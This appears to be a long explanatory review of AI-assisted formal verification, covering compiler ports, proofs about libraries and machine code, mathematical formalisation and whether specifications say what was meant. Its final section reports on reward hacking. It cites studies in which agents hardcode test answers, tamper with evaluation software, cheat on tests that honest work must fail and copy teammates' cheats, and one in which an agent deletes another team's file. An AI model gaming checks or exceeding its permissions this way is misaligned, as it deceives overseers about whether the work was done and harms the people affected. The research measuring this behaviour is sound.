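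Wang and colleagues used AI agents to move CompCert's core from Rocq to Lean. The relevant parts of the current version had grown to 149,038 lines, and one expert directing many agents finished the port in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction, and most were about organising the work. Some agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and others compared the translations with the originals. Work on most of the 4,908 proofs began only after this comparison. The first comparison found 1,091 statements that the translation had reduced to "true", which is trivial to prove.

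The six-week figure does not apply to writing a new verified compiler, because the agents had the original proofs as a guide. Agents can also improve the existing compiler. GPT-6 Astra worked on the Lean and Rocq versions for 24 hours each, and every variant it kept had to satisfy the main theorem. On 29 small test programs, code from its best Lean variant ran in 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert, and code from its best Rocq variant ran in 2.3% less. These results are weak evidence that Lean is the better language for such work, because there was only one attempt per version and the figures include differences between the two starting compilers.

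### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem, and they avoided one expensive step, writing specifications by hand. Many open-source projects already have fuzz tests, each of which passes random bytes to a library through a fixed series of calls. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Lim and colleagues describe the procedure:

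1. Compile the library and its fuzz test into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors and undefined behaviour into crashes.
2. Combine that program with formal models of the processor and of Linux to generate a theorem, roughly "this test passes on every input".
3. Have Claude write a proof in Rocq, which Rocq's kernel checks.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, have it patch the library, generate a new theorem for the patched program and prove that instead.

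An agent could make the theorem easy to prove by patching a library until the library did nothing. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of all changes.

Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to reach but a proof has to cover. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

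The theorem is precise about what it covers. For every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory error or failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places the program in memory. The conditions are:

- The program is a single file for RISC-V processors that contains all the library code it needs.
- It runs as one thread of a Linux process that behaves as the model describes.
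- It calls the library only in the way the fuzz test does.

Most people run these libraries on other processors and combine them with other code when the program starts. The test can also miss bugs that appear only in calls it doesn't make. In an example from Lim and colleagues, reading once from an open file is safe but reading twice is not. seL4's proofs cover everything the kernel should do, but a library can satisfy most of these theorems and still give wrong answers, because code that never crashes can still compute the wrong result. Some fuzz tests check more, for example that decompressing a compressed file restores the original.

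The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody needs to read the proofs, but a model has to generate them, and Lim and colleagues list using fewer tokens among the improvements the method still needs. They also suggest reusing proofs for components that several libraries share.

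In two cases, the same study covered correctness as well as crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python. On more than 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter and ordinary Python agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

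### Proofs about the software people run

The no-crash proofs were easier because they did not cover common processors. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 worked on verifying programs for x86 processors, which most PCs and servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a run of an x86 Linux program from loading to exit.

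Much of the difficulty comes before the program's own code starts. The standard Linux library, glibc, executes about ten times as many distinct instructions during start-up as the smaller library in Anthropic and Theorem's proofs. One function that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the glibc version for the chosen processor and 14 in the smaller library. The theorem states how every run that reaches the program's main function must end, but it does not rule out a crash during start-up. It also assumes one specific processor model, no outside interference and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. The project began only in mid-September 2026, and Leip presents the result as a research preview.

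Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved much richer properties of parts of the main implementation of the widely used Signal messaging protocol, in unmodified ARM machine code. One theorem concerns forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents searched for proofs without human help. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, and users have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

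In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) divided the work similarly for a common decompression library. Agents wrote the proofs, and people kept control of the specifications. One component, `lzma_decode`, took 1,595 agent sessions. The verification also exposed a case of undefined behaviour in the library.

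### Searching for mathematical proofs

Human reviewers have long been a bottleneck in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. A prize offered in 1908 for a proof attracted 621 incorrect attempts within a year. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

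A proof checker makes it practical to search through a huge number of bad attempts. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

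The acceptance formula shows why checker quality matters so much in a search like this. Suppose only one attempt in 100,000 is correct. A checker that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones would pass about 5,600 wrong proofs for every correct one. For 99% of accepted proofs to be correct, its false acceptance rate must be below one in 11 million. A sound proof kernel has a rate of zero, so every proof it accepts is correct, however rarely the agents succeed. Adding agents therefore raises the chance of finding a proof without letting wrong ones through.

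Agents also don't have to find a whole proof in one attempt. After the kernel accepts a lemma (an intermediate result), every other agent can build on it without rechecking it.

Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, reports that the Lean verification of the Navier–Stokes result took 17 hours, compared with an older estimate of 40 hours to formalise a single textbook page. Thakker concludes that the effort required fell about ten-thousandfold. This is doubtful, because an hour on a large computer system is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's work.

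A Lean proof also does not show who deserves credit for an idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Formalising a proof can require a lot of organisation even when the proof is already known. Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to translate a simplified version of Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others. Each agent could use the map to choose its next target, and could search plain-language descriptions to find lemmas that others had already proved.

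The agents finished in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. They wrote about six billion tokens (word fragments) and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The final proof includes 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems they proved. Excluding routine code, about 7% of the proof is left over from the failed attempts. This doesn't affect the proof's validity, because Lean checked the leftover material too.

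Demand for machine-checked proofs is growing. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, many with formal proofs. Anthropic expects formal proofs to become common alongside written ones, but doesn't think they should replace explanations that people can follow.

### What users still have to trust

The bugs that remained in lean-zip, a compression program with a proof, were in parts the proof did not cover. Ten AI agents wrote the program in Lean and proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte restores the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would suggest the code was already proved, and had a Claude agent attack the rest.

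In about 106 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find that the archive reader, which no theorems cover, uses the file size declared in an archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive that declares a file size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes. This sum wraps around to zero at $2^{64}$, so when a program requests $2^{64} - 1$ bytes, the runtime reserves only 23, and the program then writes past the end of that space. The proofs could not reveal this error because they are based on the assumption that the runtime is correct.

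The table lists the main parts that must be correct for a proof to be trusted, apart from the theorem statement, which may not express what people wanted.

| Trusted part | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | It accepts an invalid step | Recheck the proof with a separate kernel |
| Axioms | An added axiom assumes what needed proof | List every axiom the theorem depends on |
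| Compiler and runtime | They turn correct source code into a faulty program | Use a verified compiler, or prove the compiled program |
| Model of the machine | The real processor or operating system behaves differently | Compare the model with the real system on many inputs |
| Hardware | A fault corrupts the check or the running program | Repeat the check on other machines |

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, which mathematicians use routinely. An agent that can't prove a function safe could add "this function is safe" as a fourth, and the kernel would then accept every conclusion drawn from it. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so anyone who checks the list can easily catch this. Wang and colleagues checked 75,348 declarations in their compiler and found only the standard three. Anthropic made the same check for Fermat's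 theorem and used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib.

Verifying the compiled program removes the compiler from the trusted base, which is why Zellic, Google DeepMind, and Anthropic with Theorem all work with machine code. The proof then depends on the model of the processor being correct. Translation into the proof assistant can also introduce errors. SP1 is a system that certifies that a program ran correctly, and in its account of Lean proofs about SP1, the Ethereum Foundation includes two translators in the trusted base. One converts SP1's rules from Rust, and the other converts the official RISC-V specification.

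Testing can find errors in these trusted parts. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean line by line. The proofs are about the copies, so before proving anything, the agents ran each copy and the real function on tens of thousands of inputs and compared the results. A second agent then reviewed the work. The project has covered about 16% of the interpreter and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

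*Keel* tested its proved checker in a similar way, because the proof assumes that the real compiler and memory behave as the model describes. The checker never crashed, froze or leaked memory on about 64 million altered proofs.

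## Whether the specification says what was meant

A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that this leaves open whether the formal model behaves like the real code and whether the formal statement expresses what people wanted. Proofs about compiled programs, like those of Zellic and Google DeepMind, narrow the gap between model and code, but they don't address whether the statement matches what people intended. AI models now write many of the statements as well as the proofs.

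### A proof that zero is the largest order

Suppose a model writes the specification for the shop's `largest` function, and its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it. The proof takes one step, and the checker accepts the program for every list, including 5, 3, 7, where the right answer is 7. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Verified but Vacuous* to show how little an accepted proof can mean. The postcondition also rejects the right answer on a day with only refunds, because the largest amount is then negative.

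Such a theorem has a precondition $P$, a postcondition $Q$ and a program $f$:

$$\text{for every input } x: \quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f(x))$$

If $P$ is never true, or $Q$ is always true, the theorem holds for every program that finishes, and the proof is vacuous. More often, a condition is wrong only for some inputs or outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates four such faults with a function that finds a number in a sorted list. The function should return the number's first position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing.

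| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition excludes valid inputs | It requires every value to be larger than the one before | The proof does not cover lists with repeated values |
| Precondition allows invalid inputs | It does not require a sorted list | A correct program that relies on sorting fails |
| Postcondition accepts wrong outputs | It allows any position of the number | A program can return 3 for the number 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, where the first position is 1 |
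| Postcondition rejects correct outputs | It does not allow −1 | No program can pass, because a missing number has no acceptable answer |

A precondition that is too strict or a postcondition that is too loose leads to false acceptances. The opposite faults lead to false rejections, which are easier to notice because the proof fails.

### What "verified" meant in two pipelines

Vempaty and colleagues separate three questions that a single "verified" score combines: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the proof refers to a specification, and whether that specification captures the requirement.

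They first reproduced a published pipeline in which a model writes programs in Dafny, which checks them and translates them into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, making ten attempts at each task. For every accepted program, they checked whether at least one postcondition mentioned a predicate or function defined in the specification. The last two rows of the table show shares of the accepted programs.

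| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Have any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Have a postcondition tied to a defined specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The pipeline's prompt is a plausible cause. Its worked example has no postcondition, only sample tests. Dafny assumes during verification that these tests pass, and leaves them to be run later. For most of these programs, Dafny proved only basic properties, such as that the program terminates. The programs were mostly right, and 92.6% of those for HumanEval passed its standard tests, but the proofs were not evidence that they were right.

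Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference does not prove that a statement is empty. A meaningful postcondition written out in place, such as "the result is twice the input", fails their check, while a named predicate that is always true passes, so the 1.9% is not the share of programs with a meaningful proof. The 94.7% of accepted HumanEval programs with no postcondition is a firmer figure, because those programs had no claim about the result to prove.

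The second pipeline, which Vempaty and colleagues built themselves, rejects any component whose postconditions do not refer to the specification. Still, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. These failures could come from a poor specification, the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that connects each program to its tests, or mistakes in the tests. The study does not separate these causes.

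A working program can also have a faulty specification. On the second set of tasks, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the programs' specifications, partly by running each postcondition on right and wrong answers, and only 535 specifications (40.7%) passed. For the other 781 programs, the evidence that the code works comes mainly from the hidden tests.

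### Translations that repair the mistake

Mathematicians face the same problem when a model translates a statement from ordinary language into Lean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. The shop's version would be "some order is at least as large as every order". Swapping "some" and "every" gives "for every order, some order is at least as large", which is trivially true because each order is as large as itself. Lean accepts both as well-formed statements, and the reversed one is much easier to prove.

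Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested in *FaithformBench* whether translators preserve errors, which matters when the translation is meant to find mistakes in a model's reasoning. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as free of errors, and had a model alter each one to make it invalid. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a proving model then tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of an invalid step, the translator had changed the meaning, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction.

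One altered step was "$3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 51$". The correct value is 45, since $3^{x+2} = 9 \cdot 3^x$. A system called Kimina translated the step with $x$ as a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the theorem has an impossible hypothesis, from which anything follows, including the false conclusion. When the step had the correct value, Kimina correctly made $x$ a real number.

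All four systems trained specifically for translation often made silent corrections. Goedel handled correct steps best of the four, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training systems to produce provable statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections much less often. The method gives only a lower bound on unfaithful translation, because a system that turned every valid step into $0 = 0$ and every invalid one into $0 = 1$ would get a perfect score.

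Feedback from the compiler can cause silent corrections too. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system for checking students' proofs, experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was a small slip by the student, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not compile a faithful translation of the slip, so the system kept revising the translation until the mistake was gone.

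*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two model judges accepted the translation as faithful for only 57.7% of them. (Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5%, from an earlier version of the paper.) Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors.

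Giving GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages, and no other tool, raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203. The number judged faithful rose from 45 to 127, and the number that compiled but were not judged faithful rose from 9 to 76. The error messages helped a lot, but counting only successful compilations would have overstated the gain.

Newer models have closed much of this gap. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced Lean that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the sole judge, accepted 83.3% for each. Two models other than the judge reviewed the 54 rejections, classified only 4 as translation errors, and attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge or defective textbook statements. The true error rate is unknown because one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5, the textbooks are public, and nobody reviewed the accepted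 translations.

A judge's rejections are less likely to be correct as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of all translations are bad, 79% of the ones it rejects are bad, but that share falls to 8% if only 1% of all translations are bad.

### Specifications for programs

In 2025, proofs were a bigger obstacle to verified AI-written code than specifications were. *Verina* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, but completed a proof for only 4.9%. Proofs have since become far easier to produce, so the specification is now the harder part to trust.

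Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications for Verus on 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Each problem has test cases for all four faults in the binary-search table, and a specification counts as correct only if it classifies every case correctly. Many of the cases come from contestants who wrote inputs to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, though all three models have since been superseded.

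The tests needed to include cases that a specification should reject. With only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which the model had written a faulty specification and found that it had solved 153 of them in Python, so its failures did not come mainly from the difficulty of the problems.

A model that reads faulty code can copy the fault into the specification it writes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), some AI-written specifications would have let a verifier accept an incorrect program. Over half of these (82% for GPT-5.5) repeated the code's fault, and the rest were too weak. This is a reason to write the specification before the code, or at least without showing the model the code.

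### When the model does not match the code

A proof about a formal model applies to the real program only if the model and the program behave alike. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can write such models for eleven real systems in which several threads or machines work at once. The models are in TLA+, a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next.

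The project began when its researchers asked Claude for a model of etcd, a data store that uses a method called Raft to keep its copies consistent. The result passed the syntax checks and ran, but it was the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code.

SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes two subtler errors in a model of ZooKeeper, a service whose servers elect a leader by voting. When a server changes its vote, the real code overwrites the old one. The model Claude Sonnet wrote kept both, so it could reach vote counts that never occur. It also blocked messages from a newer voting round, while a real server updates its round number and then processes the message. The model never reached states that the real system enters in every election, so a proof about the model could not reveal a bug in those states.

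To detect such differences, Cheng and colleagues add logging to the real system and run it. In the current version of the test, they split the log into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. A program then checks whether the formal model allows each step. Leading AI models scored near 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on this check and 41% on whether the formal model preserved required properties.

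Those figures are for language models without a specialised agent around them. The same team's agent, Specula, gets full marks on both measures for the current tasks, but those marks cover only what the logs recorded. SIGOPS reports that in one run, one of a lock's actions was missing from the log because the program had never used it.

### Ways to test a specification

The easiest test is for vacuity. A verifier can try to prove that the precondition is never true or that the postcondition is always true. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 7,081 AI-written programs that Verus had accepted along with their specifications, and it flagged only 104. Most of the programs came from older models, such as GPT-4o, so the rate may differ for current ones.

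Running each specification on right and wrong examples was much more revealing, and 23.6% failed. Of the specifications that passed every example, Wang, Jiang and colleagues could prove only 63.2% equivalent to a reference specification. The rest are not all wrong, because a proof attempt can fail for other reasons and the reference itself can be wrong.

Finding gaps in a specification depends heavily on which wrong examples are chosen. The shop's `largest` function must return a number that is in the list and is at least as large as every number in it. For the list 5, 3, 7, the wrong answer 0 breaks both requirements. It shows that the postcondition "at least 0" is too weak, because that postcondition accepts it, but a specification that lacks only one of the two requirements will still reject 0 and look correct. The answer 8 breaks only the first requirement and the answer 5 breaks only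 the second, so testing both will reveal either omission.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues found this weakness in their own examples when they made 943 small changes to specifications that had passed. The examples exposed 81.8% of the changes. In one task, the examples did not expose the removal of a condition because every invalid input also broke a remaining condition. They also did not expose any of the 72 changes that made a postcondition stricter. The program still satisfied the stricter version, so its correct outputs could not reveal the change.

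Examples also inherit errors from the reference that labels them. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious reference specifications and found likely defects in 36. One of the 36, for a function that returns the smallest value in a list, did not require that value to be in the list. Five models included the missing requirement in 11 accepted specifications, and the comparison marked all 11 as different from the reference. After the researchers repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 matched it.

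**Comparing model and program.** Tolmach and Klaus recommend a low-effort check for translation errors, which is to run the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs, as Andrews and Zhang did for Python's interpreter. The check covers only the inputs tried, and it cannot reveal a bad specification. If the real program has a bug, a faithful model has it too, and a weak postcondition will accept both.

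**Mechanical translation.** Engineers can translate code into a formal language with a program that applies a fixed rule to each construct of the programming language, instead of asking an AI model to rewrite the code. Correcting a rule corrects every translation that uses it. The translator stays in the trusted base unless engineers prove it correct, as CompCert's developers did with their compiler. Mechanical translation is less useful when the model deliberately simplifies a design, because engineers must then argue separately that the code's behaviour fits the model. Like random comparison, mechanical translation does not check the specification.

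**Independent restatement.** The agents in *Beyond the Library* (2026) translate a Lean theorem back into ordinary language and compare it with the original text. This directly checks whether the theorem says what was meant, but it depends on a model noticing the difference. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own Verus specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that Agarwal and colleagues' tests had shown to be wrong. Two judges from different companies did better on Lean statements. A human expert confirmed 67 of the 70 statements that both had accepted.

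Two separately written formal statements can be compared more strictly, because a proof can establish that they are equivalent. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations and found proofs for 113, including 67 pairs with different wording. The search left the other pairs undecided. Equivalent translations can still both be wrong if the translators misread the original in the same way.

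A person can review a one-page specification even when the proof has a million lines. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates research papers into Lean. Experts who reviewed its output judged 473 of 494 items faithful. All 494 had compiled, so Lean alone would not have revealed the other 21.

Reviewers also disagree and make mistakes. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues had reviewers judge 69 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and pairs of reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. In two cases, the majority approved a translation that Lean later showed to be wrong.

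A short statement can also depend on definitions elsewhere. One translation in that study said that if a set of square matrices contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each, it also contains the identity matrix. This is true if every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, so the theorem is false. Three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Reviewers need to check the definitions behind a statement as well as its wording. Trying a very small case, such as a set with one matrix, can expose an error that is easy to miss when reading.

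## When AI systems satisfy the check and not the task

*Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The new version was useless as a database but passed its tests, presumably because no test read the data back later.

Reward hacking means satisfying a check or reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. Test suites have accidental gaps, and these matter much more when the generator is searching for ways to pass.

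### How optimisation makes a check less informative

A filter that examines one output per task has to catch only the mistakes the generator happens to make. Suppose the filter runs ten tests, and a typical wrong program has an independent 75% chance of passing each one. Only 5.6% of wrong programs would pass all ten ($0.75^{10}$).

Suppose an agent keeps trying a task it cannot solve. If it writes a new program each time, every program has the same 5.6% chance of passing all ten tests, but the chance that at least one passes grows with each attempt. If the agent sees which tests failed, it can keep the code that handles the others and change only the rest. After $n$ attempts, each test has passed at least once with probability $1-0.25^n$, so the latest program passes all ten with probability $(1-0.25^n)^{10}$.

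| Attempts | A new program each time: chance that any has passed | Changing only what failed: chance that the latest passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 11% | 52% |
| 3 | 16% | 85% |
| 5 | 25% | 99% |

In the right-hand column, the false acceptance rate has risen from 5.6% to 99%, although the tests are the same and the program is still wrong. Honest programmers also use failing tests as a guide, but this becomes a problem when each change handles the failing case and leaves the underlying fault in place.

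Training can also lead a model to satisfy the check and not the task, across many tasks at once. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones that passed. Developers use this method a lot for code and mathematics because nobody has to grade the outputs by hand. But training also reinforces outputs that passed the check without doing the task.

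Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 1% of its attempts at hard tasks, and the shortcut always passes the check. In the rest, it tries to solve the task, and 2% of those attempts succeed and pass. About a third of the passing attempts then come from the shortcut. If each round of training makes the model copy the approaches that passed but teaches it no new skill, the shortcut's share of all attempts grows from 1% to 34% after one round and 96% after two. Over those two rounds, the pass rate rises from 3% to 96%, while the share of tasks the model really solves falls from 2% to 0.1%.

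On easy tasks, where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, two rounds raise the shortcut's share only from 1% to 1.2%. Real training moves in smaller steps and also teaches skills, so the outcome depends on whether skill or shortcut use grows faster. Still, the example suggests that the danger is greater on hard tasks, and a study of models that had finished training found related evidence. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three puzzles and made each puzzle harder in five steps. Most of the five models took the shortcuts more often as difficulty rose.

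### What reward hacking looks like

Most reported cases fall into five groups, each of which exploits something the check does not examine.

| Kind | What the agent does | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a requirement | Improves what is measured at the expense of something else | The abandoned requirement |
| Fitting the tests | Gets the tested cases right without solving the general problem | All other inputs |
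| Tampering | Alters the tests, the scoring software or the reported result | Whether the evidence is genuine |
| Finding the answer | Obtains a solution it was supposed to work out | How the agent got its result |
| Picking a lucky result | Repeats a noisy measurement and reports the best score | The runs it left out |

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent finds the answer through information it was not meant to have.

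The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that, during training on software issues, one of the team's own models overfitted its work to the visible tests in 30% of runs, interfered with the evaluation software in 8% and retrieved a ready-made solution in 4%. An automated reviewer assigned these labels, which mark behaviour that could lead to an undeserved pass, but many of the runs failed anyway.

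### Visible tests against hidden ones

One way to measure reward hacking is to compare an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on hidden tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Each visible test covers a single feature. For a database, one might test joining two tables and another might test grouping rows. The hidden tests combine the same features, as real queries do, and require nothing beyond the specification. The reference solutions pass both sets.

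The measure is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in almost every case, but their hidden results varied widely. The coding agent Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies tested. Weaker models had larger gaps, but even the strongest had one. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up stored answers to the visible tests.

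Gaps also grew with the size of the task. The headline figure of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code describes the worst tenth of runs, where the fitted line gives about 27 points. Size accounts for only a modest part of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

Part of the reason may be that the number of visible tests did not grow with program size. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or one per 96 lines, while the long ones average 54 for 45,600, or one per 844. A larger visible suite might have narrowed the gap, but the study did not include one.

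Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably help either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and the worst gaps often grew. This fits the arithmetic above, because an agent that fixes one visible failure at a time can keep adding special cases without building parts that work together.

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An ordinary bug can make code that handles joins and groups separately fail on a query that uses both, so an agent that tried its best would get the same score as one that cheated. Whether the cause was a bug or cheating hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to ship the program, but it does matter for choosing a remedy.

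### Tests that honest work must fail

A faulty test can separate satisfying the check from doing the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025, gave three coding agents 154 problems along with test files that they could read and edit. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents wrote the expected answers into their code at most 2.1% of the time. On the other nine, where the tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules, OpenAI's agent hardcoded answers to four problems, Anthropic's to three and Google's to two. Nine problems is a very small sample and the models are old, but the difference is large.

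ImpossibleBench, a benchmark, deliberately introduces such faults. One visible test requires a result that contradicts the task, and the instructions forbid special treatment of tests. An honest agent can submit correct code that fails the test, or report that the test is wrong. An agent whose code passes must have cheated, so the researchers don't need to judge its intentions.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this design in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Working alone, 7% of agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, where each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a single sentence, included only in the teams' instructions, which said that code would count as accepted once it passed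 the tests the agents could see. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

Cheating then spread through the record. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not undo the effect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Agents who see a rejected cheat still see working code for a test that no honest solution can pass.

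Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model in the study and two open models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one bad test. The percentages therefore describe how agents respond to this kind of situation and don't show how often it arises at work.

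### How often current agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, covers newer models and more varied tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios are meant to resemble ordinary work, and Gray Swan keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts as cheating such behavior as interfering with the scoring, achieving a goal by means that defeat its purpose, or going beyond what the agent was allowed to do. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

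| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences in rank mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

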